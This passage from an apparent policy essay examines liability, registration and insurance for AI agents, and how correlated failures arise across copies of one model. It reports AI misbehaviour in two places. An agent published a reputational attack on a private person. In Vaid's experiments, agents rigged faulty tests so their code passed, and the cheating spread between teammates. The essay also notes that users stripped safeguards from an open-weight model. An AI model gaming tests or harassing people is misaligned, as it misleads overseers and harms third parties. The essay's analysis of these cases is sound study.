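They reply that courts can already make owners pay, despite limited liability, when a company has too little capital for its business, and that a legislature could abolish the protection if experience showed it should. Making owners pay usually requires a lawsuit after the harm, so requiring a minimum amount of capital would be a better safeguard.

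Argentina's government took up a version of the idea in May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill to allow "automated companies". These would have to include the word *Automatizada* in their names and would pay for harm from their assets. Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI has no money to lose or body to imprison. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a registered company would have assets that courts can take. But they criticise the bill for omitting the register and keys that would let a victim identify which company to sue.

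Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering an "artificial intelligence company" that could sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name under regulators' supervision. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the scheme and the head of a firm that is building it wrote the plan. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would create a company to protect its owners from liability for what their agents do. That is a fair question unless the owners have to put up enough money in exchange for the protection.

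These companies would not have helped Shambaugh if forming one were voluntary, because a hobbyist who wants to stay anonymous will not register as the owner. Arbel and colleagues therefore think governments will eventually have to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public.

### Four ways to find or replace a defendant

The main remedies differ in how well they work when the operator is abroad or runs an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download:

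| Remedy | Open-weight model on a home computer | Operator abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Registering agents | The model runs whether or not anyone registers it | Can be a condition of doing business in the country |
| Duties on payment and computing firms | Matter only when the agent needs one of these firms | Work if the firms are within reach |
| Compulsory insurance | Careless operators may ignore it, but a common fund can still pay victims | A local insurer can pay, and the fund covers those without one |
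| Constraints built into infrastructure | Restrict what the agent can do on a platform, not the model itself | Apply to users everywhere |

**Registration** can let a victim find out who owns an agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier that works like a number plate. Strangers could not identify the owner from it, but a registry could disclose the owner through a legal process if the agent caused harm. Rajagopalan's scheme has six layers, borrowed from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's whole life, and suspension. The European Union's much narrower rule requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it as a first step.

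If GitHub had required such an identifier, Shambaugh could have asked a court to order the registry to name the operator. But the operator might have passed the agent off as human, and GitHub can detect that only by also asking its human users for more proof of who they are, and many of them have good reasons to stay anonymous.

**Duties on other firms** deal with operators who won't register. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares them to American employers' duty to check that a new worker may legally work. A company that did business with an unregistered agent would face a penalty. A government could then stop an agent from doing business by cancelling its registration, even if its owner lived abroad. Rajagopalan compares an unregistered agent to a ship that flies no country's flag, since nobody can force such a ship to register but ports can turn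 it away.

This works best on agents that need to rent computers or move money. An agent with its own hardware, stolen passwords or cryptocurrency can avoid much of it, as Cowen and Pearson admit. MJ Rathbun needed models from commercial providers, so those companies could have demanded its registration. They could not have done so if its operator had run an open-weight model at home, although the agent would still have needed a website to publish on.

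James Broughel adds that governments can abuse such pressure. From 2013 the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses, including payday lenders. He would avoid this with an open rule, and would also charge agents a small fee per transaction. The fee might deter an operator who sends millions of messages, but it would not have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing one blog post.

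**Compulsory insurance** makes up for an operator's lack of money. Suppose the company with $20 million in assets has to insure against the full $100 million. A fair premium is $2 million without the safeguards and $1 million with them, so spending $500,000 on the safeguards now saves the company $1 million. The insurer must be able to check that the safeguards are in place and to pay many claims at once. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes that operators at the highest of three registration levels post a *surety bond*, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed amount. He hopes registration data would let an insurance market develop without a government mandate, but an anonymous hobbyist is especially unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily.

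Victims of uninsured agents would need another way to be compensated. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* describes no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A levy on companies that sell computing power could fund it. This would help someone in Shambaugh's position, but it would give the operator no reason to be more careful.

**Constraints built into infrastructure** make some acts impossible instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) propose such constraints for AI that runs on networks no single party controls. They distinguish an *accountability gap*, where nobody can find the person responsible, from an *incapacitation gap*, where the person responsible cannot stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency.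 A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running.

GitHub could hold an agent's posts until an identified person approved them, and a payment network could refuse large transfers without a human signature. Hu and Rong accept the worry that engineers would then make rules for everyone without any vote or appeal. They say that such rules must be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and must not let their makers dominate others. The law can also still address the company that builds the platform.

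### Hit-and-run drivers, shell companies and hackers

Defenders of existing law can reply that unreachable wrongdoers are not new. Drivers flee accidents, fraudsters hide behind companies with no assets, and hackers work under false names from countries that won't extradite them. Broughel makes this argument about identity checks at banks, which remain in use even though some criminals have always evaded them. He thinks the problem isn't specific to AI, though AI could make it much bigger.

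The reply is right that the law can tolerate some wrongdoers it cannot reach, but it has not relied on ordinary liability to deal with them. Britain required number plates on cars from 1904 and insurance against injuring other people from 1930. In 1946 insurers set up a body to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, and it later compensated victims of untraced drivers too. These measures fit the hidden-motives reply because they do not prescribe what drivers should care about. But Parliament and the insurers had to add them, and no equivalent exists yet for AI agents.

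Cheap autonomous agents also make it easier to harm people anonymously. A hit-and-run driver has to be on the road, and a hacker needs time and skill. MJ Rathbun's operator could harm Shambaugh without being present or having a hacker's time and skill. Suppose 200,000 people each run one such agent, and one agent in a thousand attacks someone's reputation each year. There would be 200 victims a year. If each loses $10,000 and unmasking an operator costs $30,000, none of them has a financial reason to sue, although together they lose $2 million.

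Another difference is that the operator may not know anything has happened. A driver who flees knows he hit someone, and a hacker usually wants money, which gives the police a lead. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, MJ Rathbun's operator had no motive for the attack and learned about it afterwards, so there was no plan for an investigator to uncover. In that case, the threat of a penalty could have worked only before the attack, by persuading the operator to supervise the agent.

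A shell company also needs someone to sign its papers and move its money, and that person may make a mistake or talk to the police. An agent can keep running after its owner dies or loses interest, as long as its computing power is paid for, and it may have no accomplice who could report it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Waymo corrected a fault in every affected car within 12 days. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot do this, because it does not control the copies on other people's computers. It also cannot see what those copies are doing. Hu and Rong cite research by Casper and colleagues, who examined 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and found that filters, usage policies and central monitoring give no reliable assurance.

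Liability for the developer is also less certain. If someone retrained the model, merged it with another company's and gave it new instructions before it did any harm, the developer will argue that those changes caused the injury. The European Union's new product liability rules do not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product. This protects volunteers, but it means the victim of a hobbyist's agent can sue only the hobbyist.

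A legislature could make developers strictly liable for whatever their published models do. That would give victims a defendant who can pay, if they can show which model was involved. It would also make the developer pay for the acts of strangers it cannot supervise, and many developers would stop publishing models that researchers and small companies use.

Hadfield's registration scheme for advanced models would at first have left out open-weight models because they were then too small to meet the threshold she and her colleagues proposed. She expects the threshold to change as smaller models improve. She leaves open the harder question of whether anyone should check the registration of a model that a business downloads and uses only internally.

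When the developer publishes the parameters, it controls how the model tends to act, and every copy keeps that disposition until someone changes it. This gives those who want law to specify values a better argument here than in most of the other cases, because a court may never find the operator and the developer cannot correct the model later. For payments, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu similarly suggest that developers could train agents not to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to, rather than rely only on identity checks.

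Such training will not stop people who want to do harm. Arbel and colleagues note that users removed most of the safeguards from a version of an open-weight OpenAI model. But careless people seldom go to that trouble. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently did not try to disable any safety training, so a stronger disposition against publishing attacks on private people might have been enough to stop the agent. A law could require developers to test for that disposition before releasing a model.

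Such a law would still have to reach the developers, and some of the most popular open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, come from China. An American legislature could require US websites to offer only models that had passed the test, but it could not prevent someone from downloading another version from a website abroad.

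## Insurers' AI exclusions: one error repeated across identical copies

Insurance is another old way of dealing with people whose motives are hidden. An employer can insure against theft by its staff, although no insurer can tell which bookkeeper will steal. The insurer sets its price from past claims and relies on bookkeepers not all stealing at once. In 2025 and 2026, many American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude harm caused by AI from their ordinary business policies.

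The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him as calling this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". His reason for the exclusions has little to do with motives. Unlike MJ Rathbun's victim, who could not find anyone to sue, the victims of a shared error may know which company to sue, but there may be too many of them for it to pay.

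### What the exclusions cover

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which in July 2025 published exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes the three main versions, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) if the harm arises out of generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, says a builder who used AI only for one estimate on a job could lose cover for a later claim.

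The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an even broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text, which applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. The exclusion expressly includes a chatbot's promises, so a company in Air Canada's position would have no cover under such a policy. It also includes failing to notice that someone else's message came from an AI. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, by Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh, discusses another exclusion that extends to AI that contractors use on the customer's behalf.

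Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed AI exclusions by April 2026. The Information reported that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By the end of July, an insurance marketplace had counted 4,078 state filings, 2,369 of them in force.

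Those figures count filings, not policies. An insurer that files the same form in 30 states adds at least 30 to the total and may never use the form. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, one of the people who helped write the ISO forms told Jergler he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Kalinich's reason does not justify exclusions this broad. A builder's bad estimate is usually a single loss, and insurers routinely pay for single losses. An exclusion aimed at correlated failure would apply only when one fault affected many customers at once. Chubb has reportedly written such an exclusion for "widespread" incidents, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

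The broader exclusions must reflect other worries. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* says that insurers have cited the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the danger of large-scale harm. Opacity does cost insurers money. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* points out that it can raise legal costs, because a company may struggle to show why its system reached a decision.

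Insurers cannot see a bookkeeper's reasons any more than a model's, but they can estimate the risk of a bookkeeper's errors from decades of claims. They have few AI claims, ranging from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors. They often do not know whether a customer uses AI. Better records would solve much of this problem, even if no one could tell why a model acted as it did.

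### Who still sells cover

Several companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered policies that pay if a model's accuracy falls below a level agreed with the customer. Payment depends on the model's results, so these policies require no explanation of its reasoning. AIUC, a San Francisco company, offers up to $50 million per customer, but only to those that pass an audit that outside testers repeat every quarter. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Some British insurers are also adding express AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

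Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that cyberattack insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, says there have been very few AI claims so far (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

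They may well be right about ordinary losses, but shared faults are harder to insure because a limit on each policy does not limit total claims. If 1,000 customers use the same model and each has $25 million of cover, one fault could produce claims of $25 billion. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. It lists dependence on a few model providers among the obstacles.

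### Ten thousand agents and one developer

Suppose 10,000 agents run on one developer's model, and each has a 0.001 chance of causing a serious loss this year. The expected number of losses is ten regardless of how the failures are related, but that relationship affects how far the actual number is likely to be from ten.

The *pairwise correlation*, ρ, measures how closely two agents' failures go together. It is 0 if one agent's failure reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. For *n* agents that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose also that the developer can afford to pay for 1,000 losses and no more:

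| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.01 | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 32 | 316 |
| Share of the expected loss that the developer pays | Nearly all | Nearly all | A tenth |

If the agents fail independently, an insurer that holds enough money to pay for 25 losses has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of running out. If they all fail together, the insurer owes nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and 10,000 payments in the remaining year.

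Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a hidden fault, which would make each agent fail 1% of the time, and that without the fault no agent ever fails. The correlation between agents' failures is then only about 0.01, but among 10,000 agents there would be about 100 losses if the fault exists and none if it doesn't.

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer, but it helps little when the agents' losses are correlated. With a million independent agents, the standard deviation of losses is only 3% of the expected losses. If the correlation between agents is 0.01, the standard deviation is still more than three times the expected losses, as it was with 10,000 agents.

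However, a correlation of 0.01 barely weakens deterrence, because the developer can usually still pay. Deterrence suffers when all the copies fail at once. Suppose each loss costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A round of testing would cost $3 million and halve the risk, so it is worth doing. If failures are independent, testing saves the developer $5 million in expected damages, which gives it good reason to pay for the testing.

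If all the agents fail together, the developer can lose only the $1 billion it has. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, its expected damages are $1 million, and halving the risk saves it only $500,000. It will not pay for the testing unless it has a reason other than damages. This is the judgment-proof problem again, now in a company with a billion dollars. The developer would need $6 billion for the threat of damages to justify the tests.

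As with smaller companies that cannot pay, insurers could restore the incentive to test by charging lower premiums to developers that ran the tests. But this is the risk insurers are least willing to cover. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks.

The effect of an exclusion on the companies that *use* AI is less clear. A hospital that can afford its own losses may become more careful once no insurer will pay for them, but it may not know what to fix because someone else trained the model. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover from OpenAI to the fees it paid in the previous twelve months. An injured patient can still sue the developer, because those terms do not bind patients, but the limit weakens the pressure on the developer from the customers best placed to notice a fault.

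### How alike different models' mistakes are

Companies could use different models to reduce the danger, but this helps less when the models make the same mistakes, as they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

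Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

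These comparisons exaggerate the difference between models and people. Examiners write wrong answers to be tempting, so students who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. A fairer test would give the questions to people too. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared both on creative tasks and found that different models' responses were much more alike than different people's.

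Researchers call heavy reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that two employers can hire worse staff overall when they share an accurate algorithm than when each uses its own, less accurate judgment, because the shared algorithm doesn't give the second employer an independent opinion.

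Monoculture can also lead every employer to reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, compared with about 20% when each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model.

Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful recruiters would have rejected them too. Peng and Garg also argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about the same number of people get jobs and those the algorithm favours have more offers to choose from. But that would not help someone like Derek Mobley, if one program really did reject him at company after company, because he could not improve his chances by applying elsewhere.

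### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also fail together because they read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Someone who had tested these agents one at a time would expect about one agent in a team of sixteen to cheat. At Vaid's 94% rate, a single accepted cheat would lead about fourteen of the other fifteen to cheat too.

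The word "accepted" came from an automatic check that looked only at whether the code passed the tests. This was outcome review with a bad measure of the outcome, and the check's approval encouraged other agents to cheat. Having an AI reviewer read the code helped only partly. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% of agents warned afterwards still cheated.

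Cheating probably spreads partly because a teammate's cheat shows how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, cheating spread to 30% of the agents on one problem when the honest ones stayed silent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

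The results also depended heavily on the type of model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so buying from a particular company doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat. Still, a team of different models may include one that refuses to join in, which is not assured when every model is a copy.

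### One update and 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had failed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

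Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover no more than a fifth of it. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3 billion. Delta Air Lines said it lost $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which said its contract with Delta limited its liability to a few million dollars.

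CrowdStrike's engineers traced the crash to an update that called for 21 values when the program supplied only 20. The program was not opaque in the way a neural network is. The danger of running identical copies is therefore separate from the danger of hidden motives, and it would remain even if the developer published every line of the program's code.

The CrowdStrike outage, in which a fault in ordinary software harmed thousands at once, also weakens a distinction that CSIS draws between AI and such software. CSIS argues that a fault in a widely used model could cause harm on that scale, while a cyberattack on one organisation does not automatically spread to others with the same software. Insurers still sell cyber policies after the outage, but they may have been lucky that CrowdStrike noticed its mistake within minutes. A model could give slightly wrong advice about drug doses for months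 before anyone noticed.

### Mistakes that people share

Defenders of existing law can point out that human errors are correlated too, because people learn from the same teachers, follow the same fashions and obey the same rules. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to securities made from thousands of American mortgages, on the assumption that most borrowers would not default together. House prices then fell across the country, and borrowers defaulted together. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the official US inquiry.

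International rules had let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, which encouraged many banks to buy the same kind. AIG, now among the insurers seeking AI exclusions, had sold protection against default on those securities. The US government committed about $182 billion to rescue AIG.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that only machines fail together, and no AI system has yet caused a loss on that scale. But to prevent the next crisis, governments made banks hold more capital and show regularly that they could survive a severe recession, rather than relying on lawsuits. These rules don't prescribe what bankers should value, so they are consistent with the hidden-motives reply, but they apply before the harm instead of after it.

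Shared mistakes are also a problem for negligence law, because its objective standard is useful for identifying people who are worse than their peers but much less useful when the peers are wrong too. Until about 1990, for example, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of cot death. A parent who sued would probably have lost, because the doctor had acted as a reasonable doctor would have at the time.

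Courts can reject the custom of a whole industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for the loss of two coal barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. But courts seldom reject the customs of doctors. The Colombian results suggest that if courts decide whether a legal chatbot's mistake was negligent by comparing it with other leading chatbots, the others will often have made the same mistake.

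### Sharing the cost of a disaster

The nuclear industry offers a precedent for losses that no single company can pay. Private insurers would not fully cover American reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which adds roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

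Britain set up a similar pool for terrorism in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove insurers out of that market. The United States created a federal scheme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. CSIS describes a proposal from AIUC and others to do the same for AI. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, and the industry would contribute to a fund in the low tens of billions.

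A pool compensates victims more easily than it deters failures. If ten developers each promise to pay for up to 1,000 losses when any one of them fails, together they can compensate all 10,000 victims in the earlier example. But the developer at fault still pays for only a tenth of the harm, so it has as little reason as before to run the $3 million tests.

The other nine developers, however, now stand to lose money if it is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute through which they inspect one another's plants. An AI pool could similarly require inspections and charge developers more if they did badly. The government also licenses reactors and can shut them down, so reactor safety has never depended on liability alone.

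AI risks would be harder to pool than nuclear risks. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places, and a meltdown would be obvious. A model may be part of millions of business processes, and people could argue for years about whether 10,000 bad decisions were one disaster or many separate mistakes. Merck and its insurers had a similar dispute after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, spending years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. A law creating an AI pool would have to define what counts as one event.

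### When copies act differently

Copies of a model do not all do the same thing, because they receive different instructions and documents. The fault behind Waymo's recall was in every car, but it could appear only in cars that encountered a school bus. Suppose a model misreads an unusual clause that appears in one lease in 1,000, and 10,000 copies each read a different lease. About ten copies will misread their lease, and these failures are independent even though every copy has the same fault. An insurer that knew the rate could price this risk as easily as it prices car accidents.

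Shared faults therefore become dangerous to insurers in two situations. One is when nobody knows the rate, as with the hidden fault that had a one-in-ten chance of existing. Testing can help a lot, and identical copies need less of it. If the fault makes 1% of jobs go wrong, a tester who tries 300 representative jobs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The result applies to all 10,000 copies, whereas an employer with 10,000 staff would have to test each of them.

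In the other situation, something reaches all the copies at once, such as an update, a malicious message or a sudden market change. Tests on separate jobs will not reveal how the copies respond. Vaid's agents had the same parameters whether they worked alone or in teams, yet cheating rose from 7% to 94% once they could see an accepted cheat. A shared context can make copies behave more alike than any test of a single copy suggests, even though different contexts make them behave less alike.

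A regulator could deal with much of this without prescribing values. It could require developers to release updates to a few customers first, test agents in groups, and hold enough capital or insurance to cover a failure that affects everyone. It could also stop hospitals or banks from all depending on one model, though this would help less than it seems because different models make some of the same errors.

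The same reasoning counts against a statute that specifies values in detail. If every developer had to train the same disposition, a mistake in the statute would appear in every company's models, and customers could not escape it by switching. The rules that encouraged banks to buy the same securities had a similar effect. A law that specifies the harm to avoid but lets developers choose how to avoid it is less likely to make all their models fail together.
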